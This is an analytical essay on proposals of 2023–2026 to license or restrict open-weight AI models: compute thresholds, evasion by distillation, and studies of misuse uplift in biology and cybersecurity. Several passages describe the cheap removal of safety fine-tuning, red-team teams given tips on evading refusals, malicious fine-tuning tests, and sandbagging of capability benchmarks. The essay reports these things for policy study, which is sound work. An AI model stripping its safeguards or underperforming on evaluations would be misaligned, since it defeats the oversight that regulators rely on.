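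The two senators announced their plan on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. The text, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, is an outline for legislation rather than a bill. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence.

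The outline doesn't mention open weights, but a separate part calls for export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversary nations. These restrictions might have affected open release more than the licence would. Anyone in those countries can download a model from a public website, so a strict rule on transfers would apply to publishing the weights of any model it covered.

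Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. A copy of the outline from September 2024 in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* is still labeled "proposed". According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the senators' later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment.

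### Conditions that a publisher cannot meet

A developer that releases open weights can meet many of the proposed requirements, such as notifying a regulator before training, assessing the risks, and inviting outside experts to test the model. Conditions that apply after release are harder to meet.

A typical licence condition is that the developer keep the weights secure. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft, which a developer can provide until it publishes the weights. Whether the condition would allow publication depends on its purpose. If it is meant to stop thieves from releasing a model before anyone has tested it, it can lapse once the developer decides to publish. If it is meant to keep the model away from criminals and hostile governments, it amounts to a ban on publication. None of the proposals specifies which purpose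 the condition would serve.

Another condition is to monitor how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can log requests, notice that an account is trying to write malware, and close it. After publishing the weights, it sees only what people choose to make public, such as research papers, complaints and modified versions on model-sharing sites. Microsoft wanted monitoring to ensure that deployed models stay under human control "at all times", which no publisher of weights could promise. Anderljung and colleagues recommend a weaker condition, repeating a short version of the risk assessment every three months or so. The publisher of a model could do this as well as anyone, but if the new assessment found a serious danger, it could do little more than warn people.

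Licensing conflicts most clearly with open weights when a model needs to be corrected or withdrawn, since a publisher can't change or recall the copies that people already have. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a model at short notice, "for example by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". They evidently meant to allow an exception for models that appear safe to publish. A legislator who made the rollback condition part of every licence without that exception would ban open weights for all licensed models, perhaps without intending to.

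Even a regime that allows open release could delay it. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four levels of assessed risk, each with its own rules for deployment:

- If severe risks are extremely unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, frontier regulation adds no restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risks but remain notably uncertain, the developer may have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
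- If the model has some severely dangerous uses as well as safe ones, the developer must use strong safeguards, which may include checking customers' identities and restricting fine-tuning.
- If the developer can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model.

A developer could freely publish the weights only at the first level. At the second, the model would in practice have to stay behind an API for a year, even though nobody had found a problem with it, because a public download would also reach high-risk parties. The paper estimates that other developers commonly match or improve on a new hosted model within one to two years, so the model might no longer be close to the frontier by the time its developer could publish the weights.

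### One application, step by step

Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a firm that wanted to publish the weights of a model about as capable as GPT-4 would clearly need a licence, since the senators named GPT-4 as an example of a "sophisticated" model. A firm with a slightly weaker model could not be sure, because the outline doesn't define that term. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a supportive commentary by an advocacy group, says that legislation must include specific criteria.

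The firm then has to show that it maintains the four programmes.

| Condition | What the firm can show | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | An assessment of how people might misuse the published model | How much risk is acceptable |
| Testing before deployment | Test results, including results after testers have fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards | Which tests the firm must run, and what counts as failing |
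| Data governance | Records of the training data and how the firm chose it | What standard the data must meet |
| Incident reporting | Reports from users, researchers and the press, but no logs of private use | Whether the firm must look for incidents that nobody reports to it |

On a narrow reading of the text, the firm qualifies because it has all four programmes and nothing requires it to keep the weights private. The oversight body would audit its paperwork and grant the licence.

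The Center for AI Policy wanted a much closer examination, with particular attention to technical safeguards, among other matters. It would cover what the developer had done to make the model safe, how well those measures worked, and any significant limitations. A developer releasing weights would have to admit that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

Second, the licensing body should evaluate information security, including which parts of the model the developer intends to share, with whom, and how it will prevent unauthorised access. The firm would answer that it will share the weights with everyone, so no access would be unauthorised after publication. The Center for AI Policy refers to the senators' letter to Meta for possible questions, and an official who used that letter would ask why an API would not be enough. In June 2023 this was only a question from two senators,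 but a firm applying for a licence would need a convincing answer.

The body should also examine dangerous capabilities, using the firm's analyses of the model's ability to write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself without human help, and deceive people strategically. The application could still succeed if the model can do none of these things even after skilled testers fine-tune it, because it then matters less that users can strip its safeguards. If the model does well on any of the tests, the answers about safeguards and sharing count heavily against publication.

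Most applications would probably fall between these cases, but the framework has no standard for approving them and doesn't place the burden of proof on either side. If officials had to approve publication unless testing showed a danger, the licence would work as something close to a duty to assess, whereas requiring the firm to prove that publication is safe would create a presumption of hosted access. It is also unclear whether the licence covers the company or each model. If it covers the company, a licensed firm might be able to publish its next model without applying again.

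The firm could still face lawsuits after getting a licence. The senators wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm that their models cause. The Center for AI Policy went further and proposed that developers pay for tangible damage above $100 million even without proof of negligence. It also wanted victims to be able to recover the full amount from the developer when the criminal who misused the model cannot pay. A company that hosts its model can reduce this risk by cutting off dangerous customers, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Liability on these terms might therefore lead a firm to keep the weights private even with a licence to publish them.

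The framework also does not address how licensing would apply to those who modify a published model. A university that fine-tunes one might count as developing a sophisticated general-purpose model itself. If so, every serious user of the weights could need a licence, which would defeat much of the purpose of publishing them.

### Incumbents and concentrated control

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, objected that licences would benefit the leading AI companies. The suspicion is reasonable given who asked for them. Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI and sold access to GPT-4 through its own cloud service. Its proposal would have required developers of powerful models to use licensed data centres, which Microsoft was well placed to supply. It also offered to help governments define the threshold and the licence requirements, so it would have helped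 decide which of its competitors needed a licence and how they could get one.

A commercial motive doesn't make a proposal wrong, and positions on licensing didn't simply follow company size. IBM, also a large incumbent, opposed regulating the technology itself. Some supporters had no models to sell. The director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that a new organisation might be needed to license AI software.

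Supporters mostly replied that careful design can limit the advantage to incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a blanket exemption for models below a very high compute threshold. A company that can afford that much computing power can usually afford lawyers and testers too. The government could subsidise compliance for smaller organisations above the threshold. The senators' framework would impose strong conflict-of-interest rules on the oversight body's staff, to limit movement between the regulator and the industry.

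These measures may well protect small companies that host their models. They do much less for developers of open weights, who can't meet the conditions however much they spend. Meta had plenty of money in 2023, but it couldn't recall a published model any more than a university could. A small start-up with an API would find a roll-back rule easy to satisfy. Companies that already sold hosted access, whether large or small, therefore stood to gain most from such a rule.

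Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, objected more broadly in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate control over the technology. This concern remains even if the regulator is honest and compliance is free, because a few licensed companies would still hold the only copies of the most capable models.

Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. They propose strong powers against the abuse of market dominance, and government support for wide access to systems with low risk and high benefits. They also argue that regulation moves power from private companies to accountable governments, but concede that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse that power.

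This reply is only partly convincing. Wide access to low-risk systems is useful, but Howard's objection concerns the most powerful systems, which would stay with the licensees. Competition law can more easily stop a company from overcharging its customers than make them independent of it. Whether the concentration is worth accepting depends largely on marginal risk. It is harder to justify if publishing the weights would add little to what criminals can already do.

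### Could a regulator judge the applications?

A licensing official would have to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish, and in 2023 there was limited science on which to base that decision. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and that nobody had a rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would have them. New abilities can also appear after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools.

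The people who understood the models best mostly worked for the companies that would apply for licences. If officials know much less than applicants, they may come to rely on the applicants' own account of the risks, and the objection about expertise then becomes another form of the objection about capture. The paper suggests several remedies:

- hiring more technical experts into government;
- consulting a wide range of interest groups and independent specialists;
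- moving officials between roles;
- requiring them to wait before they take a job with a company they have regulated.

It also recommends investing in tests and standards before strict enforcement, because rules written too early could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change.

The Center for AI Policy proposed a fast track for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud-detection software. This would free experts for the hard cases, which would include applications to publish frontier models.

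Weak evidence about a model's capabilities is a bigger problem for open models than for hosted ones. Microsoft reported that, despite rigorous testing before release, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's capabilities only through controlled releases to users. A regulator can license a hosted model for controlled release, see what users discover, and tighten the terms or withdraw the licence if something goes wrong. It has to decide whether to license the release of weights before it has that evidence, and it can't correct a mistaken approval. An official who was equally unsure about two models would therefore have good reason to license the hosted one and refuse the open one.

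## Where would the line have been drawn, and what would have been forbidden above it?

Most licensing proposals of 2023 left a future regulator to decide which models needed a licence and whether a licensee could publish the weights. But between December 2023 and April 2024, three groups of authors gave figures for where regulation might start and described rules that would have kept most models above those figures from being downloadable. Two of the three also proposed prison sentences.

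### Gladstone's action plan

In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned a study of the security risks of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology. Gladstone delivered its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), fifteen months later. The department did not adopt the report's plan, and the first page states that the views are the authors' own.

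Gladstone AI's *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* proposes a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with rule-making and licensing powers. Companies would need the regulator's permission to train and deploy models above one level of computing power, and Congress would make it illegal to train models above a second, higher level, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The plan also says the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violators. Such a ban would have mattered immediately to Meta, whose planned Llama 3 was likely to be an open model at the level of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Ban on Open Source AI Models*.

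Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that his team had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid the recommendation. They made it because safeguards are cheap to remove and publication can't be undone.

Harris and colleagues frame the choice of limits in terms of "breakout timelines", meaning the time an actor would need to train a system as good as the current best from scratch. A longer timeline gives governments more time to notice what is happening and prepare. In their example, the rules would make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months, even on worst-case assumptions.

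A simplified calculation turns a target like this into a limit. Breakout time is roughly the compute needed to train the model divided by the compute the actor can use each month. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, but one outside estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep an actor 18 months away from GPT-4, a government would have to limit it to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP a month, which is why the plan also includes controls on AI chips. Weights are a concern because an actor who can download an equivalent model doesn't have to train one, so its breakout time falls to roughly the time the download takes.

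The full plan includes a worked example with four tiers of models. The second tier starts at 10^23 FLOP and the third at 10^24 FLOP. Developers of second-tier models would have to check the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and a score of 70% would move a model up to the third tier. A leak of a third-tier model's weights would count as an irreversible event that could threaten national security. The fourth tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, and developing these models would be forbidden for now because the risk of losing control of them is considered too high.

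Many readers took these numbers as Gladstone's proposal, and critics found them extreme, since the fourth tier would probably have included GPT-4. Edouard Harris replied that the numbers only illustrated how a regulator could calculate thresholds that fit together, and he thought any specific number could soon be out of date. The executive summary supports his account, since the authors write there that they expect regulators to set their own thresholds. It is therefore wrong to cite the plan as a call to ban models above 10^25 FLOP. But Harris's reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because the example thresholds were the best available guide to how strict the authors' principles would be in practice.

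### Harris's "No Exemptions"

David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to work at Meta; he is not one of the Harrises at Gladstone. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) looked for rules that would apply specifically to open-weight models, which he calls "unsecured". He concluded that there was very little need for such rules, because nearly every one he could think of made sense for hosted models too, although developers of hosted models would find it much easier to comply. He therefore chose the subtitle "No Exemptions", aimed partly at EU negotiators who were then considering an exemption for open models.

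His first recommendation is to pause all new open-weight releases until developers meet a list of requirements. One is that bad actors must not be able to remove a model's safety features with significantly less effort or money than training a similar model would take. No open model of the time came close to meeting this requirement. Removing the safety features from the largest Llama 2 chat model cost under $200, and that cost would have had to rise several thousandfold. The requirement would therefore amount to a ban until someone invents much more durable safeguards.

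After the pause, developers would have to register and license models above a threshold, and independent auditors would check them. A regulator could block a release and revoke the licences of developers who repeatedly broke the rules, but Harris does not propose prison. Developers would be liable for harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and websites that distribute their models, such as Hugging Face, would also be liable to some degree. Harris also wants developers and these websites to withdraw open models that lack robust watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output) by a set deadline.

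Harris would let developers publish their models if they could show that nobody can repurpose them for harm. He therefore proposes hosted access as the default, combined with licensing. To preserve some of the benefits of openness, he suggests that governments fund public infrastructure for building secured models, so that a few companies do not control them all.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

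The third proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, was a complete model bill that members of Congress could introduce or borrow from. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced it in April 2024. The introduction to the Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) links the bill to the part of Gladstone's plan on a regulator and legal liability. The bill's regulator has the same name as Gladstone's, though the Center did not agree with everything in the plan.

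The bill that the blogger thezvi reviews in *RTFB* would sort models by how much concern they raise. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start as a low concern and face no restrictions. Above that line, a developer would have to register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of a list of benchmarks, it would become a "high-concern" system and the developer would have to stop training. A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. The regulator would later define a more dangerous category with stricter requirements.

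Publishing weights would not be illegal as such, but the permit criteria for a high-concern model include how well the applicant restricts access to the weights to other permit holders. The deployment criteria include plans to trace the system, to prevent its use in countries without adequate safety laws, to prevent later changes that make it riskier, and to shut it down if necessary. thezvi argues that an open model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, namely these four and the one on evidence that the model is robustly aligned.

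The drafters evidently saw the problem. One clause requires the regulator to consider both the risks and the benefits of open-source frontier models fairly, and it rules out automatic decisions. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, relied on this clause in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, responding to a critic's claim that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users. He replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules without disadvantaging open approaches.

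This reply is fair for models of low or medium concern, which seem to need no permit for publication, but weak for high-concern models. A fee waiver doesn't help an applicant who can't show how it would shut the model down, and a regulator who waived that requirement for open models would be dropping it where shutdown is hardest. thezvi, who supports the bill's main ideas, thinks the rest of the system would make sense only if high-concern models with open weights were illegal.

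Someone who trained a model after the regulator had refused a permit, or knowingly broke a permit's conditions, would commit a felony and face 10 to 25 years in prison. A developer whose permit required it to keep its weights private could presumably face the same sentence for publishing them. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year in prison, so people who downloaded the weights could be breaking the law too. Developers would be liable for harm even if they were not negligent, and could not use open release as a defence. In an emergency, the government could suspend permits and seize weights. Green-Lowe stressed that these emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

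### How to calculate training compute

All three proposals contain compute thresholds, and anyone can roughly check which side of the line a model falls on. For a standard language model,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 has a simple explanation. To make a prediction about one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

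Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company published with open weights in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table compares this figure with the three proposals and with the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and California's bill SB 1047. The bill used the same threshold as the order, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*.

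| Rule or proposal | Compute line (FLOP) | Where Llama 3.1 405B falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's example tiers | 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 | In the top tier, at 3.8 times its lower limit | No permission to develop it, so no weights to publish |
| Harris's criteria | 10^26, or any of several others | Below the compute line, but about 40 times over his limit of 10 billion parameters | Licence needed, and no open release during the pause |
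| Center for AI Policy's bill | 10^24 | 38 times the line | Monthly tests, and permits if it scores too high |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3.8 times the line | Presumed to pose systemic risk, with extra duties |
| US executive order | 10^26 | 38% of the line | Not covered by the general compute line |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | 38% of the line | Not covered as a newly trained model |

Fenwick notes that the frontier models of August 2024 were trained with about 10^25 FLOP. A threshold for extra duties at 10^25 therefore applied to models already in use, while one ten times higher, at 10^26, mostly applied to models not yet built.

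Harris's criteria are much stricter than his headline figure of 10^26 FLOP suggests. A model that meets any one of them is classified as higher risk, and one criterion is a training cost above $100,000. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If that cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, $100,000 would buy about 2.5 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is at least 2,000 times less than 10^26, so nearly every model would meet the cost criterion long before the compute criterion. Harris offered the list as "something along the lines of" what a standards body might use, and such a body would presumably have noticed the mismatch.

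In the formula, N is the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which in some models is only part of the total. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, which would be well below the EU's line if only the compute for V3 were counted.

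### How a fixed line ages

V3 is partly an example of a general trend. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ g^t after t years. Suppose that efficiency triples annually. What took 10^26 FLOP then takes

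10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

after three years. A model that was only just covered by SB 1047's line would have an equally capable successor that was below the EU's, and the successor would cross under the EU's line after only about two years.

Tripling each year is roughly the central estimate that researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published in 2024. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Performance that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^25 three years later at the slow end of this range, and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast end. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, which would give 1.6 × 10^24. Some newer estimates are higher still, and a tenfold rate would give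 10^23. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because the rate depends on which models and abilities one compares. Even at the slow rate, though, the compute needed would fall a long way in the time it often takes to pass and implement a law.

Gladstone's breakout timeline would also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, an actor that needs 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 would, a year later, need only about six months on the same hardware. To keep the timeline at 18 months, the government would have to cut the actor's permitted compute by two-thirds every year. Gladstone warned, in a passage quoted by TIME, that containing advanced AI by controlling compute "could ultimately become impractical". It suggested that the regulator could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that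 this might harm the US industry and prove unfeasible.

A more obvious remedy is to lower the threshold regularly, but this covers more developers, including many with harmless models. Even if the threshold stays fixed, more developers reach it as hardware gets cheaper. A fixed threshold can therefore come to miss efficient models with dangerous abilities while covering ordinary models from universities and small companies. Setting the threshold very low from the start would leave room for later progress, but this is how thresholds end up covering models already in wide use.

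Gladstone and the Center for AI Policy both responded by proposing to let the regulator change the thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that this would solve the problem, since updating the criteria may be difficult too. A regulator that lowered a threshold would be requiring permission for models that developers had planned to publish freely, and should expect resistance.

### Measuring capability instead

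The compute used to train a model is a rough guide to its overall capability and a poor guide to whether it can help someone make a weapon. Harris's criteria, following the executive order, therefore include a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, because a small specialised model may be dangerous in ways that a large chatbot is not.

A capability threshold measures what the regulator cares about only if the tests are good. Gladstone's example used MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and a score of 70% on it doesn't show that a model can do anything dangerous. Tests of specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, are more relevant but harder to build and interpret.

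Compute thresholds and capability thresholds also differ in when a regulator can apply them. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to book the hardware. The regulator can therefore require notice, security measures or a permit in advance. Capability tests can only begin during training, as with the monthly tests in the Center for AI Policy's bill. By then a dangerous model may already exist, and someone could steal it. This delay matters much less for a rule that only covers publication, since the developer can test the finished model before deciding whether to release the weights.

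Developers can evade either kind of threshold. To avoid a compute threshold, a company can stop training just below it, or train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation). The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE bill addressed distillation by also covering smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). California's law adds the compute for later fine-tuning and modifications to the total, according to the same chart, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Neither provision deals with a model that becomes more capable because its users give it better tools or more computing power to run on, which the Carnegie Endowment regards as an increasingly important source of both capability and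 risk.

A company can avoid a capability threshold by making its model do badly on the test. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have made it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny, and thezvi thought it should be a felony. An honest developer can also underestimate its model if its testers don't find the prompts or further training that would bring out an ability. This is a particular problem for open weights, because people who download the model can keep trying for years.

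Several authors therefore use compute only to decide which models need testing. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, crossing 10^24 FLOP triggers monthly tests, and only high scores on those tests trigger the permit requirements. The second tier in Gladstone's example works similarly. The advantage is that a misplaced line does less harm. If the line is too low, a required test takes some time and money from the developer of a harmless model, whereas a ban on publishing the weights takes the model away from everyone who would have used it.

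This arrangement still misses dangerous models that never reach the compute line, since nobody has to test them. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from an advocacy group that favours strict regulation, recommends several thresholds, including compute, and meeting any one of them would bring a system under extra scrutiny. It would also let independent auditors prohibit a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would address the same gap more slowly. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any needed changes to the definition of a covered model, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that models can create.

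Lawmakers have mostly kept the compute threshold but narrowed it by company size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the California and New York laws both start at 10^26 FLOP and put their heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test spares small developers the paperwork, but it does little to measure danger, because a small company's published weights can do as much harm as a large one's.

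## How strong was the evidence that open weights add risk?

Restricting the release of weights above some threshold makes sense only if releasing them would add to existing risks. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to test this and applied it to the studies people were citing. They found clear evidence of added harm from sexual imagery of real people, and much weaker evidence for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Later work has filled some of the gaps, mainly in cybersecurity, but none of the main studies directly measures how much harm releasing a frontier model's weights would add.

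### The marginal-risk test

The test adapts a method from computer security called threat modelling. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
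5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Many arguments about open weights leave out the second and third steps. For example, an open model may write a convincing phishing email, but the email still has to get past the same filters as one written by a person.

In the fourth step, the analyst must also choose whether to compare the open model to web search or to the same model behind an API. The second comparison requires checking how well the API's safeguards work.

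Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for one cyber threat, the use of AI to find vulnerabilities in software automatically.

| Step | Their answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups or governments use AI to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools, and need only one flaw to succeed |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, layer their protections, and pay outsiders to report flaws |
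| Evidence of added risk | They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open model |
| Ease of defence | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and the balance doesn't shift sharply as models improve |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models added little, at the time, to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software. Hosting might not have reduced that risk much either, since a request to find flaws in some code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote it. In the paper's demonstration, ChatGPT, a hosted model, and Llama 2, an open-weight model, both spotted a known flaw in the same piece of code. The conclusion covers only this threat, and the paper cautioned that the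 use of models to write malware would need a separate analysis.

The same steps led to a very different conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. A bot using older technology had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a specific person, and anyone can then use the result without special skill. Journalists and researchers had documented real victims. Defence is also difficult because many of these models run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the fine-tuned versions and the images.

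This was among the best-documented harms from open weights, but most proposed mandates would have done little about it, because a model that runs on a phone falls far below a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, and found that six left steps incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. They found that less than 1% of the material on specialist forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models, and examined the weaknesses of each available defence. The report by Seger and colleagues was one of the six incomplete studies. Its passage on malware didn't clearly identify the attackers or compare open models with web search or closed models.

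The scores meant that none of the six studies was enough, on its own, to show that open models had increased the risk. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger. Some of the authors who did the scoring worked for companies with a stake in open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, but an appendix gives reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

### What the biology studies compared

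The study most directly about open weights was a 2023 hackathon, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The 17 participants, recruited in the Boston area, ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played attackers who were open about wanting a dangerous virus. Each questioned two versions of Llama 2 70B, Meta's original and one that other developers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and could also search the web.

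The original model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody obtained everything needed for a complete plan in the one to three hours available, though one participant came very close. Both models also produced invented facts and references, which wasted participants' time.

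The researchers told participants to be openly malicious so that the original model could stand in for a future one with nearly perfect safeguards. The altered version was meant to show what would happen to such a model once its weights were public. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to obtain such agents, however good the safeguards were.

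The hackathon is good evidence for half of this argument, that removing safeguards makes a practical difference to someone with openly bad intentions. It doesn't show how much the altered model added to what was already available, because no group worked with web search alone, and the researchers acknowledged that public sources already held enough information for people with the right skills. Someone who worked hard enough to trick the original model could also get the same answers from it. Kapoor and colleagues gave the study full credit for identifying the threat, partial credit for discussing existing defences, and none for the other four steps.

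Unlike the hackathon, RAND's January 2024 study included teams without a language model for comparison. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 15 teams of three researchers, who role-played groups planning an attack. All the teams had internet access. Five also had one unnamed language model, six had a different one, and four had no model. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The teams with a model received tips on getting around its refusals.

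Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each written plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so that a plan that failed on either count would score low overall. A plan scoring 9 and 1 gets √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. They found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model, and concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan such an attack.

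A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect, especially with only four teams in the comparison group. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that the claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack might overstate the results, since the study tested only the ability to write a plan.

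A larger study by OpenAI, also from January 2024, had a similar result. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and the small improvements with GPT-4 were not statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies and added that information might not be the main obstacle for an attacker. If so, controls on later steps, such as buying materials, may do more good than controls on models.

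To isolate the effect of open weights, a study would need at least three groups: people with only the web, people with a safeguarded hosted model, and people with the same model with its safeguards removed. The hackathon compared a safeguarded model with an altered one, while RAND and OpenAI compared people who had a model with people who had only the web. RAND's null result suggests that both hosting and publishing those models carried little risk, but it can't show whether publishing them was riskier than hosting them.

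### From written plans to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest public trial of this kind, appeared in February 2026. It examined whether language models' high scores on biology tests translate into better laboratory work. By then the best models were outscoring experts on questions about laboratory procedures, but such tests don't measure manual skill or show whether a beginner would ask the right questions or know what to do with the answers.

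The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their statistical analysis plan before learning who was in which group.

Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times or so as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling.

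The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make beginners competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, and it provides little evidence about trained scientists or the more capable models released since. Like the RAND study, it compared models with the internet, and didn't compare open models with closed ones. Still, if the best models of the time gave novices only modest help, weaker open models probably gave them no more.

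### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI came closer to testing the effect of releasing weights. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, assuming that somebody else would try later. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on exercises that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

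The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a better test of open weights than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, because it includes some of what a downloader could do. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it measured capability in tests, not harm. Because it compared the model with other open models, the amount of capability it could publish without adding much risk also depended on what its competitors had already published.

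### How far open models trail closed ones

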